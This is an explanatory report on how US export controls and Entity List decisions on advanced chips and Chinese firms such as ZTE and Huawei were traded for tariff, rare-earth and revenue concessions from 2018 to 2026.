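# US chip export controls and entity listings as trade concessions and sources of revenue

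## What are export controls and entity listings supposed to do?

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. The United States controls exports of weapons and of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses and include advanced chips for artificial intelligence. It also keeps a blacklist, the Entity List, of foreign companies and organizations to which nobody may send US-controlled goods without a license. The official grounds for both are national security and foreign policy. Since 2018, however, the US government has several times relaxed a restriction, or offered to, in return for progress in tariff talks, supplies of Chinese rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics), or a share of a company's sales.

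### The statute and the agency

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives the president power over exports of dual-use items. Under its statement of policy, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, the government is to use export controls "only to the extent necessary" and after weighing the effect on the US economy. It may restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security, or items whose restriction would significantly further US foreign policy or meet an international obligation.

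The statement then gives a longer list of purposes. Controls should keep goods out of weapons proliferation, terrorism and hostile military programs. They should also preserve "the qualitative military superiority of the United States", strengthen the defense industrial base, and carry out foreign policy, including the protection of human rights. Congress treated technological leadership as a security interest in its own right, one that depends on American companies staying competitive in world markets. It acknowledged that controls tend to work less well when one country imposes them alone on goods that buyers can easily find elsewhere. Under the statement, the government may use this authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" on the list.

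Those objectives do not include raising money for the Treasury or winning tariff concessions, and the U.S. Code separately bans fees for license applications. But "foreign policy" and "defense industrial base" are broad terms. An administration can argue that a trade truce serves foreign policy, or that a new factory serves the industrial base.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. It maintains the list of controlled items, writes the Export Administration Regulations, issues and refuses licenses, and investigates violations. BIS does not always write the rules it issues. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, according to a BIS press release (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains that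 the rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

### How a license application moves

An exporter who needs a license applies to BIS. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* gives the bureau nine days from registering the application to approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, ask for more information, return it, or refer it to other departments. Defense mainly reviews items with national security and regional stability implications, and Energy mainly reviews those that raise nuclear proliferation concerns. State reviews the widest range of issues, from missile technology to human rights concerns such as crime-control equipment.

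Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

When the departments disagree on a case, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides first. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote. Further appeals go to the Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the secretary of commerce, and then to the president. The regulations allow 90 days for a case to be decided or referred to the president. The wait can be longer, because the 90 days exclude time officials spend checking on the buyer, seeking another government's assurance about how the buyer will use the goods,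 or negotiating conditions with the applicant.

Negotiation is an ordinary part of licensing. When BIS plans to deny a license, it must tell the applicant which changes, if any, would lead it to reconsider, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. They usually negotiate over the items, buyers and uses, because a license covers only particular ones.

An application's chance of success depends heavily on the review policy that BIS has set for the item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on its facts. Some lawyers describe the presumption as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). However, BIS clarified in October 2023 that it can still consider and approve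 individual applications under the presumption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A change from one policy to the other can therefore open or close a market while the license requirement stays in place.

### Getting onto and off the Entity List

Controls on items apply to whole categories of goods, while the Entity List applies to named buyers. According to BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities*, the government may list a foreign company when it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Examples include supporting terrorists, supplying conventional weapons against US interests, and obstructing an inspection of where goods ended up. A company can also be listed if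 officials in its country persistently block such inspections.

An interagency End-User Review Committee decides which companies are listed. Commerce chairs it, and its other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* lets a majority of the committee add a company but requires a unanimous vote to remove one or change the terms of its entry. Any member department can propose a removal, and a listed company can request one in writing. The committee can remove a company that has stopped the conduct that led to its listing and is unlikely to resume it, or one that no longer poses a significant risk.

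One skeptical department can keep a company on the list, but only at the committee level. A department that loses the vote can appeal through the same process used for license disputes, where majorities decide and the president makes the final decision. A president who wants a company off the list for trade reasons can therefore have it removed without changing the rules.

Listing a company restricts its suppliers, who must get a license before sending it any item named in its entry. BIS allows almost none of the usual exceptions, and the requirement also applies when the listed company is only an intermediary in the deal. BIS sets out in each entry how strictly it will review applications, so it can treat two listed companies very differently. Trade can continue after a listing. The Congressional Research Service reports that between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS licensed exports worth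 over $100 billion to two listed Chinese companies, the telecoms firm Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

For years, an entity listing covered only the named company and any subsidiaries named with it, which gave companies a reason to restructure. In September 2025, BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed ones.

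### Chips made abroad, and letters to single companies

Contract manufacturers in Taiwan make many of the chips that American companies design. Selling these chips to China can require a US license even if they ship from Taiwan and never enter the United States, because the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment.

BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* contain several versions, each of which puts a product under US jurisdiction if it meets two tests, one for how it was made and one for where it is going. A chip meets the first test if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is a product of such technology. In the version for advanced computing, a chip of a controlled type meets the second test if the seller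 knows that it is bound for China or certain other countries, or for a company headquartered in China, wherever that company operates. In the Entity List versions, a chip meets the second test if the seller knows that a specially marked company on the list is a party to the deal, or that the chip will go into that company's products.

Advanced chip production relies on American tools and software, so the foreign direct product rule gives Washington some control over factories it does not otherwise regulate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expanded the rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from foreign chipmakers that use US technology.

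BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. The U.S. Code allows it to tell exporters "individually by specific notice" that they need a license, and lawyers call the notice an "is-informed" letter. BIS can use one when it sees an unacceptable risk that a shipment will get around a listing, that a buyer is a front for a listed company, or that a buyer threatens US interests. BIS can give the notice by phone first, as long as it follows up in writing within two working days. The letter specifies what needs a license and how BIS will review applications, and it binds only the recipient.

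BIS can impose a license requirement faster by letter than by published rule. If it learns of a suspicious order, a rule may come too late and would alert the buyer. A letter is also easy to withdraw. In late May 2025, BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licenses for sales to China, and by early July it had lifted the requirement.

### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS moved from restricting particular Chinese companies to restricting China's access to a whole class of technology. It created new control categories for advanced logic chips and for chipmaking equipment with uses in advanced computing and supercomputers, and widened the foreign direct product rule to match. BIS later described these as critical changes "to address U.S. national security concerns". The Congressional Research Service describes the stated aims as restricting China's access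 to advanced chips and its ability to make them, limiting the AI and computing that such chips allow, and preserving the US lead. These aims responded to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which seeks to put commercial technology to military use. The controls covered Nvidia's leading AI processors, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with the speed of the link between processors cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.

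In October 2023 BIS closed that opening. It began to judge chips by total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation a chip can do, and by performance density, which is that figure relative to the chip's size. Slowing the connections between chips no longer exempted them, so the A800 and H800 came under control. BIS also required licenses worldwide for certain uses on behalf of companies with headquarters or a parent in China, so that a foreign branch could not buy what the head office could not. The reasons for the controls had not changed. Nvidia responded with another set of chips for China, among them the H20. This pattern matters for what came later, because engineers can use a threshold to design chips that their company may still sell.

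Four chips recur in the bargains of 2025 and 2026. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fall just below the thresholds, and its American rival AMD did the same with a chip of its own, but BIS later required a license for the H20. The H20 is based on the H100 and has fewer processing cores, but it keeps HBM3, a high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor quickly. That makes it well suited to inference, the running of an AI model after its training. The other two, the H200 and MI325X, are stronger chips that BIS had kept under a presumption of denial.

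| Chip | Maker | Memory and performance | Control status for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | HBM3 memory; a modified H100 with fewer cores, optimized for inference | License required from spring 2025; sales approved in August 2025 |
| MI308 | AMD | AMD's reduced-performance chip for the Chinese market | Sales approved under license in August 2025 |
| H200 | Nvidia | Nvidia's second-best AI chip in December 2025 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case review |
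| MI325X | AMD | In the same regulatory class as the H200 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case review |

### Transactional use

In this report, "transactional use" means granting, easing or withholding a security control in return for something unrelated to the security risk the control was meant to address. Governments routinely attach conditions to licenses, so a condition alone does not show that they have traded security away.

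Export controls can be used as concessions in trade talks. International Trade Insights (2025) reported that the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year as part of a deal with China announced on November 1, 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) later prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. The companies covered by the rule remained as closely tied to their listed owners as they had been before the deal.

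A control can also raise revenue. In August 2025 BIS approved H20 and MI308 sales to China on terms that would give the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. The payment did not change what the chips could do or who could use them.

Finally, the government can use export licenses to obtain investment. For example, Washington could let a foreign state buy advanced chips on condition that it also put money into American factories.

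An ordinary license condition, by contrast, directly addresses the risk posed by the export. Before approving a sale, BIS may ask the buyer's government for an assurance that the buyer will use the goods appropriately, which makes the export safer if the assurance is reliable.

What Washington gets in return may also have security value. Rare earths are used in weapons as well as cars, so a shortage of them is a security problem. But obtaining rare-earth magnets does not make a chip less useful to a military. Such a deal exchanges one risk for another. Whether or not it is a good deal, it counts as transactional, because Washington eases the control for a reason unrelated to the danger that justified it.

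For some measures, it is harder to tell whether the purpose is security or revenue. Since January 2026, BIS has required an independent laboratory in the United States to test H200-class chips before they go to China, to confirm that they stay within the permitted technical limits. This looks like an ordinary security condition, but media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service say it is widely accepted that the requirement serves to bring the chips onto US soil, where the government can collect a 25 percent import tariff on them.

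## How did ZTE and Huawei become part of the tariff talks of 2018 to 2020?

In 2018 and 2019, during a tariff war with China, President Donald Trump twice offered to ease export restrictions on a Chinese telecoms company. The first was ZTE, which makes network equipment and inexpensive smartphones. It regained its American suppliers within three months. The second was Huawei, a much larger rival. Trump said Huawei might be part of a trade deal, but the company stayed on the Entity List, and BIS tightened the restrictions on it in 2020.

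### The ban on ZTE

The ZTE case began as law enforcement. In March 2017 the company admitted 380 violations of US export regulations and agreed to civil and criminal penalties of about $1.19 billion. BIS's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018) describes a conspiracy to violate the US embargo on Iran by building telecoms networks there with American equipment, and illegal shipments to North Korea. In 2011 ZTE's legal department had drafted a memo on how to evade the controls, which the chief executive approved. During the US investigation, ZTE formed a team of employees to destroy or sanitize records of its Iranian business. Each had to sign a non-disclosure agreement with a penalty of about $150,000.

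ZTE paid $892 million. BIS suspended the other $300 million and a seven-year ban on receiving US-controlled goods, on condition that ZTE broke no more rules and told the truth. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE assured the US government that it had disciplined or would soon discipline 39 employees involved in the violations. After BIS asked for details in February 2018, ZTE admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand and that all but one of the employees had received their 2016 bonuses.

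ZTE asked for time to finish an internal investigation. It argued that it would have been irrational to risk the company's survival to spare a few employees a reprimand. BIS answered that ZTE's motives were irrelevant because the company had repeatedly made false statements and admitted it. BIS reasoned that if $892 million in penalties had not made ZTE truthful, another $300 million was unlikely to. It activated the ban on April 15, 2018.

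This type of ban, a denial order, is stricter than an entity listing because it cuts a company off from US-controlled goods outright. ZTE relied on chips, glass and other parts from American firms such as Qualcomm, Intel and Corning. Within weeks, it announced that it would "cease major operating activities", as the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported.

Officials also worried that China could use ZTE's products for spying. That April the Defense Department ordered stores on US military bases to stop selling the company's phones. But BIS said it issued the denial order because ZTE had broken export law and then lied about it.

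### Trump's reversal

In *Tweets of May 13, 2018*, Trump (2018) wrote that he and Xi Jinping, China's president, were working to get ZTE "back into business". He added that too many Chinese jobs had been lost and that the Commerce Department had received instructions. The next day, in a tweet quoted by Good Authority, he called the decision "reflective of the larger trade deal" under negotiation and of his relationship with Xi. In *Tweets of May 16, 2018*, he denied having given way, writing that nothing had happened with ZTE "except as it pertains to the larger trade deal".

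Trump gave a fuller explanation at a press conference a year later, according to the White House transcript. He said Xi had called and asked for "a personal favor", which Trump considered important because Xi led a major country and ZTE had 85,000 employees.

Beijing had also applied pressure. An unnamed source told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's chief economic adviser, Liu He, had told American negotiators there was no chance of a trade deal while the ban stood. The source expected a "mini-deal" in which ZTE would get relief and China would ease tariffs on American farm goods, returning to the status quo. Lawfare cited a Reuters report that China had refused further trade talks until Washington eased the sanctions. The details of the swap come from anonymous sources, but Trump himself said that ZTE was linked to the trade talks.

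The decision surprised many of Trump's advisers. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by WBUR (2018), reported that no interagency discussion had preceded the tweet, and that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, who was leading the talks with China, was the key figure in the ZTE discussions. A White House spokeswoman said that Trump expected Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to use his independent judgment and decide the case on its facts, which was hard to reconcile with the public instruction to "get it done".

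A former senior Obama administration official told the Los Angeles Times that other governments would learn from this that they could impose a tariff on American goods, then offer to lift it in return for lenient treatment of one of their companies. David Laufman, who had overseen criminal enforcement of export controls at the Justice Department, called the reversal "unusual and unwise", particularly if agencies had not carefully discussed it first.

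There was also a case for a lighter penalty. Chris Johnson, a former CIA analyst, said that Ross had many options between a token penalty and destroying the company, and chose to destroy it. Carlos Gutierrez, commerce secretary under George W. Bush, thought that easing the penalty had probably kept relations with China from getting worse (DGA Group, 2018). BIS could have reduced the penalty on the merits on its own, but the president announced the result before the department had worked out the terms.

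### What ZTE paid, and what China gave

BIS approved a new settlement on June 8. According to BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018), ZTE had to pay $1 billion within 60 days and place another $400 million in escrow at a US bank within 90 days. If ZTE broke the terms at any time in the next ten years, BIS could take the escrow money and impose a new ten-year ban. ZTE met both deadlines, and BIS lifted the ban on July 13.

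ZTE also replaced its entire board and senior leadership. For ten years it had to keep a team of compliance coordinators, whom BIS chose and who answered to BIS, to monitor the company in real time. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) called these the strictest compliance measures ever imposed in such a case. Ross stressed in a television interview that the department could shut ZTE down again, according to Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

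Much of the ZTE settlement was ordinary enforcement. The monitors and the suspended ban addressed ZTE's offense, and they partly answered BIS's argument in April that more fines would not reform the company. But the case was also transactional, because the US reopened it after Xi made a request and China wanted the ban lifted before it would negotiate. ZTE had not become more trustworthy between April 15 and May 13.

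Washington got few trade concessions that can be traced to the ZTE decision. On May 18, five days after Trump's first tweet, China dropped an anti-dumping investigation into American sorghum. But in July, when the first US tariffs on Chinese goods took effect, China responded with a 25 percent tariff on American soybeans. When Trump later defended the deal, he cited a $1.2 billion penalty, new management and ZTE's purchases of American products, but no Chinese trade concession.

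### Congress fails to restore the ban

Members of both parties objected to the deal, and the Senate tried to undo it. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*, from Van Hollen's office, explains that the amendment would reimpose the penalties if Trump lifted them before the bill became law. The Senate included the amendment in its version of the bill.

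The House and Senate then had to agree on a single text. In July six senators, three from each party, urged the negotiators to keep the amendment, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton. *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE* (2018) cites congressional sources who said the White House lobbied heavily against the amendment. Another explanation for its removal was an unfavorable cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office. One congressional source acknowledged the estimate but called it "cover", saying that lawmakers could have found the money and that Democrats had not fought very hard.

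Congressional negotiators dropped the penalties and kept only a ban on federal use of ZTE products, Defense Daily reported. By then ZTE had paid and BIS had lifted its order, so restoring the penalties would have meant undoing a completed settlement. *Congress to leave Trump's deal with China's ZTE untouched* (Los Angeles Times, 2018) had reported the outcome days before the final text appeared.

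Trump signed the defense bill on August 13, 2018. In that bill, Congress let the ZTE deal stand and also wrote the purposes of export controls into law, through ECRA.

### How Huawei came onto the list

Huawei entered the trade dispute through a criminal case. On December 1, 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the company's chief financial officer and its founder's daughter, at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accused her of misleading banks about Huawei's business in Iran. Trump and Xi agreed on a tariff truce in Buenos Aires on the day of her arrest.

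Ten days later Trump told Reuters that he would intervene in Meng's case if it would serve national security or help close a trade deal. John Demers, head of the Justice Department's national security division, told senators the next day that his department did law enforcement, not trade. Trump made no public move to drop the case. Meng went home under an agreement with prosecutors in September 2021, after Trump had left office.

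BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates in 26 countries and territories on the Entity List on May 16, 2019. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) based the decision mainly on a 13-count indictment. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei had knowingly caused goods, technology and banking services to go from the United States to Iran without the required licenses, and had conspired to obstruct the officials who enforce the sanctions. BIS listed the affiliates because it thought Huawei would otherwise probably use them to evade the restrictions. It required a license to supply the listed companies with any item under its jurisdiction, with a presumption that applications would be denied.

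The stated grounds were therefore narrower than the public argument about Huawei. In public, American officials warned that foreign governments would expose their communications and infrastructure if they let Huawei supply their fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks.

The timing suggests that the administration may have acted against Huawei to punish China for the breakdown of trade talks earlier in May. The United States had also raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods on May 10. But prosecutors had made the indictment public in January, while the talks were still going on, so the administration had a legal case against Huawei before it had that motive. This does not explain why it waited until May to act.

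### "Some kind of a trade deal"

On May 23, a week after the listing, Trump announced a $16 billion aid program for farmers hurt by the tariff war. At the event he called Huawei "very dangerous" and, in the same answer, said it might be "included in some kind of a trade deal" (Zumbrun and Mauldin, 2019, *Trump Administration Rolls Out $16 Billion Farm-Aid Program*). The US trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, had been trying to keep security out of the tariff negotiations, according to the South China Morning Post's *Donald Trump says Huawei could ‘possibly be included’ in deal*.

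In a letter to Lighthizer and the secretary of state on June 13, 2019, Senators Marco Rubio and Mark Warner, a Republican and a Democrat on the intelligence committee, asked the administration to decide any easing of restrictions on Huawei on security grounds, separately from the trade negotiations. American diplomats were urging allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, Rubio and Warner (2019) wrote, but Europeans had said publicly that they feared Washington would soften its own position to gain leverage in trade talks. The senators cited the ZTE reversal as a reason for that fear, and said Trump had made it at Xi's urging and against the advice of the Commerce Department's leaders.

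Trump and Xi met at the Group of 20 summit in Osaka on June 29, 2019. Afterwards Trump said that American companies could keep selling to Huawei, as long as the equipment posed no great security problem. The United States would also hold off on new tariffs on about $325 billion of Chinese goods. In return, China would start buying large amounts of American farm products "almost immediately", while the two sides were still negotiating. In *Tweets of June 29, 2019*, Trump (2019) mentioned the farm purchases and the Huawei decision together, and wrote that he had allowed the sales at the request of American technology companies and Xi.

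Trump held back the larger concession of removing Huawei from the Entity List. He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to leave Huawei until the end of the talks. When a reporter asked whether he was removing the company from the list, he first said "No, not at all". Asked again, he said officials were discussing it and would meet within days. He also called national security "paramount". Together, his answers describe a partial easing immediately and a possible delisting later, depending on the trade deal.

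China responded cautiously. Wang Xiaolong, a foreign ministry official, said that China would welcome the easing if the Americans did what they said they would, according to CGTN's *Trump* (2019).

Trump's aides played down the offer the next day. "This is not a general amnesty," said Larry Kudlow, director of the National Economic Council, in Fox Business' *No 'amnesty' for Huawei, despite Trump easing some restrictions*. Huawei would stay on the list. New licenses would cover only "general merchandise", such as chips and software available anywhere in the world, Kudlow said in The Hill's *Kudlow reassures concerned GOP*. This was a serious argument because Congress had acknowledged in ECRA that controls imposed by one country alone work less well on such goods. Senator Lindsey Graham, usually an ally of Trump, still warned of "a lot of pushback" in Congress if the concession proved to be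 major.

### What followed the offer

BIS had taken no official action to carry out the president's announcement that American companies could sell to Huawei more than two weeks after he made it in Osaka, Holland & Knight (2019) told its clients. Ross had described the policy in July in a speech at BIS's annual conference (*Remarks by U.S. Commerce Secretary Wilbur L. Ross*). He promised that the department would issue licenses where there was no threat to national security and would try to avoid simply handing American companies' sales to foreign rivals. But the same range of goods would still need a license, and the presumption of denial would remain, meaning that BIS would normally refuse.

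Huawei did get some relief from a temporary general license, which allowed certain dealings that would otherwise need individual licenses. But BIS (2019) had issued it on May 20, almost six weeks before the Osaka summit, so it did not result from the summit. It gave telecoms companies that relied on Huawei equipment time to find other suppliers. In August the US Department of Commerce (2019) extended it for 90 days to give customers more time, and added more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List on the same day. Further extensions kept the license in force until August 2020.

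The exchange announced in Osaka soon broke down. On August 1, Trump complained that China had not bought farm goods in the promised quantities, and announced new tariffs. On August 9 he said it was simpler not to do business with Huawei, but added that this could change "if and when we do a trade deal", according to MLex's *Huawei could again do business with US under new trade deal* (2019). Later that month he ruled out business with the company on security grounds, with only small exceptions, Computing's *Trump* reported. By September 4 he no longer wanted to discuss Huawei with China, calling it "a national security concern", according to Dawn's *US does not want to discuss Huawei with China, says Trump* (2019).

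Trump announced the outline of a trade agreement on October 11, 2019, and presented it as the largest deal ever made for farmers (Trump 2019, *Remarks on China-United States Trade and an Exchange With Reporters*). The two governments signed this "Phase One" agreement on January 15, 2020. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. The agreement does not mention Huawei.

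BIS licensed some sales to Huawei. In November 2019 Reuters reported that Commerce had received about 300 applications, processed roughly half of them, and approved about half of those. In October 2021 Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures showing that BIS had approved 113 licenses worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. A license's value is an upper limit, and exporters often ship much less.

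Meanwhile, BIS closed a gap in the original listing, which had done little to stop foreign factories, mainly TSMC's in Taiwan, from making the advanced chips that Huawei designed. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, so in August BIS extended the rule to those too. It also added 38 more affiliates to the list and let the temporary general license lapse.

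In June 2020 BIS also eased the restrictions on Huawei by letting American companies share some technology with it in the bodies that write technical standards, because the listing had discouraged those companies from taking part. The US Department of Commerce presented the change as a way to protect American influence over those standards, and China did not have to give anything in return.

### Was Huawei a bargaining chip?

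John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser until September 2019, wrote in his memoir, *The Room Where It Happened* (2020), that Trump saw both companies as opportunities for personal gestures to Xi. According to Bolton, Trump offered in 2019 to reverse the criminal prosecution of Huawei if doing so would help the trade deal, and in Osaka he asked Xi to buy American farm products to help him win reelection. Lighthizer, who was at the Osaka meeting, told senators that Trump made no such request, and Trump called Bolton a liar.

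Bolton had left on bad terms and had long wanted a harder line on China, but his description of the ZTE decision matches Trump's own. The claim about the Huawei prosecution is much weaker, because no public document confirms the offer and the case went ahead. In February 2020 prosecutors added charges of racketeering and conspiracy to steal trade secrets.

Trump said publicly in May, June and August 2019 that Huawei was open to negotiation in the trade talks. ZTE and Huawei received very different treatment.

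| | ZTE | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Denial order, April 2018 | Entity listing, May 2019 |
| What Trump offered | A way back into business | Some sales at once; the listing left to the end of trade talks |
| What the company got | An end to the ban in July 2018, on strict terms | Some licenses, but no removal from the list |
| What China did on trade | Kept talking and dropped one farm investigation, then raised farm tariffs | Resumed talks; promised farm purchases in 2019 and again in 2020 |
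| What BIS did next | Monitored ZTE under a ten-year probation | Tightened the controls in May and August 2020 |

Some of Trump's officials would read the Huawei column as proof that the security concerns were real and that they prevailed. There is good evidence for this view. Huawei was indicted before the talks broke down, and after the trade deal it stayed on the Entity List and faced the strictest measures. BIS's licensing also tended to follow technical distinctions. In November 2020, for instance, Qualcomm said it had permission to sell Huawei chips for use in 4G phones, which were a generation behind the 5G technology that most worried Washington.

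But the trade talks may have delayed the tougher controls, even though they did not prevent them. The administration tightened the rules four months after signing the trade agreement, when it had less to lose in the negotiations and the pandemic had soured relations with Beijing. As late as February 2020, Trump publicly complained about officials who used national security as an "excuse" to stop foreigners from buying American products.

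Procedural rules probably helped keep Huawei on the entity list. A single Commerce official could end the ZTE ban once the company had met the settlement terms, but delisting Huawei would have required a unanimous committee vote or Trump's intervention. After the ZTE deal, senators from both parties were watching for a repeat, and Trump's aides had publicly assured them that Huawei would stay on the list.

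## How did chip controls and rare earths end up in one negotiation in 2025 and 2026?

In the talks over ZTE and Huawei, China had offered mainly farm purchases and lower tariffs. By 2025 it could also threaten to halt American factories, because it refines most of the world's rare earths and makes most of the magnets that use them. In April 2025, early in a new tariff war, it began requiring licenses to export several of these metals. Within two months Washington had added restrictions on chips and chip-design software, and by July each government was lifting restrictions in exchange for the other doing the same. In October Trump and Xi agreed on a wider truce in Busan, South Korea, which now runs until January 10, 2027.

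### China's own controls

Rare earth licensing in China works much like the BIS system. An exporter applies to the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and states who abroad will use the material and for what. MOFCOM can process applications slowly to restrict supplies without announcing an embargo. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the April controls disrupted supplies enough to threaten factory production in the United States and Europe.

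MOFCOM also keeps two blacklists. Chinese exporters may not send dual-use goods to anyone on its export control list. MOFCOM added 16 American entities to that list in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The unreliable entity list can do more damage because China can bar listed companies from trading with or investing in the country. Beijing announced plans for the unreliable entity list in May 2019, two weeks after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List.

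Chinese regulators have used competition law against American chip companies too. In 2020 they required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors, according to the Congressional Research Service, and in September 2025 they announced that Nvidia had broken the terms. Nvidia was in a difficult position because US law stopped it from selling China its best processors.

### Chip-design software for magnets

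On May 12, 2025, American and Chinese negotiators in Geneva agreed to cut tariffs for 90 days, but rare earths still reached American buyers slowly. Later that month, BIS began requiring licenses to export chip-design software to China. Engineers use this software to lay out and test a chip before a factory makes it. Chinese designers relied heavily on three suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

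Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the two issues in June, after further talks in London. He told reporters that the United States had imposed measures while rare earths were not arriving, and would remove them in a balanced way as China approved export licenses. On June 27 MOFCOM described a similar exchange, in which China would approve export applications that met its conditions and the United States would lift a series of restrictions. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS dropped the software requirement in early July, after China had agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies.

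Lutnick's explanation suggests that Washington imposed the software requirement at least partly as leverage. If so, Washington gave up little by removing it, because both sides returned roughly to where they were before the dispute.

The United States still has a security interest in the software. In July 2025, the month BIS lifted the license requirement, Cadence pleaded guilty over sales between 2015 and 2021 to China's National University of Defense Technology. BIS had added the university to the Entity List in 2015 for supporting supercomputing programs and related nuclear activities. After the requirement was lifted, suppliers still needed a license to sell to the university, but they could again sell without one to many Chinese chip designers not on the list.

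### The H20 joins the bargain

BIS imposed the license requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, before the Geneva talks. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the negotiations with China, told Congress that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths.

A month later, officials described it differently. Nvidia announced in mid-July that the government had promised it licenses for the H20. On July 15, Lutnick said, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip that the United States had used in Geneva and London.

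Lutnick also argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. This argument fits poorly with his explanation that the sales were part of a deal for magnets. If H20 sales served American interests anyway, Washington gave up nothing by approving them, and China had little reason to offer magnets in return. BIS approved the sales in August, on terms that gave the government a share of the revenue.

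The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that China was reportedly also pressing Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory. Some experts regard access to this memory as a key obstacle to China's production of advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend series of AI processors.

### The Affiliates Rule and China's answer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the Affiliates Rule on September 29, 2025. BIS said in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* that the rule was meant to address diversion, in which a listed company gets restricted goods through another firm. The rule covered companies at least 50 percent owned by listed owners, counting their stakes together. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a supplier and another owned 20 percent, the supplier came under the restrictions even if BIS had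 never examined it.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the restrictions took effect immediately, with some exceptions for up to 60 days. License applications generally faced a presumption of denial. The rule covered 20,000 Chinese firms before it was suspended in a U.S.-China deal (Caixin, 2025). It also applied to Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands, because its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List.

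China announced its own expansion of export controls on October 9. They greatly widened the scope of rare earth licensing and also covered certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). One provision, which resembled the American foreign direct product rule, would have required manufacturers outside China to get a Chinese license for some goods if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of the goods' value.

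The next day Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff and export controls on critical software. MOFCOM replied on October 12 that Washington had announced a string of restrictions since talks in Madrid the previous month, including the expansion of the Entity List to affiliates. It called its own controls a normal measure under Chinese law. Less than three weeks later, China agreed to suspend them as part of a trade deal.

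### What the two governments announced after Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan on October 30, 2025, after their negotiators had worked out most of the terms in Kuala Lumpur a few days earlier. Bessent announced the suspension of the Affiliates Rule on Fox Business on the day of the summit, and the White House confirmed it on November 1. ArentFox Schiff (2025), a law firm, pointed out that the news had not come from BIS, which had issued the rule. BIS published the formal suspension on November 12, effective from November 10, by which time the rule had been in force for six weeks.

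The two governments described China's side of the bargain very differently. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. It would suspend the October 9 measures and issue general licenses, which cover many shipments at once, for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. The White House called these licenses "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023".

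MOFCOM promised much less: China would suspend the new October 9 measures for one year and "study and refine specific plans". The ministry did not mention general licenses or the April 2025 controls. On its account, China kept the licensing system that had caused the original shortage and disrupted factories.

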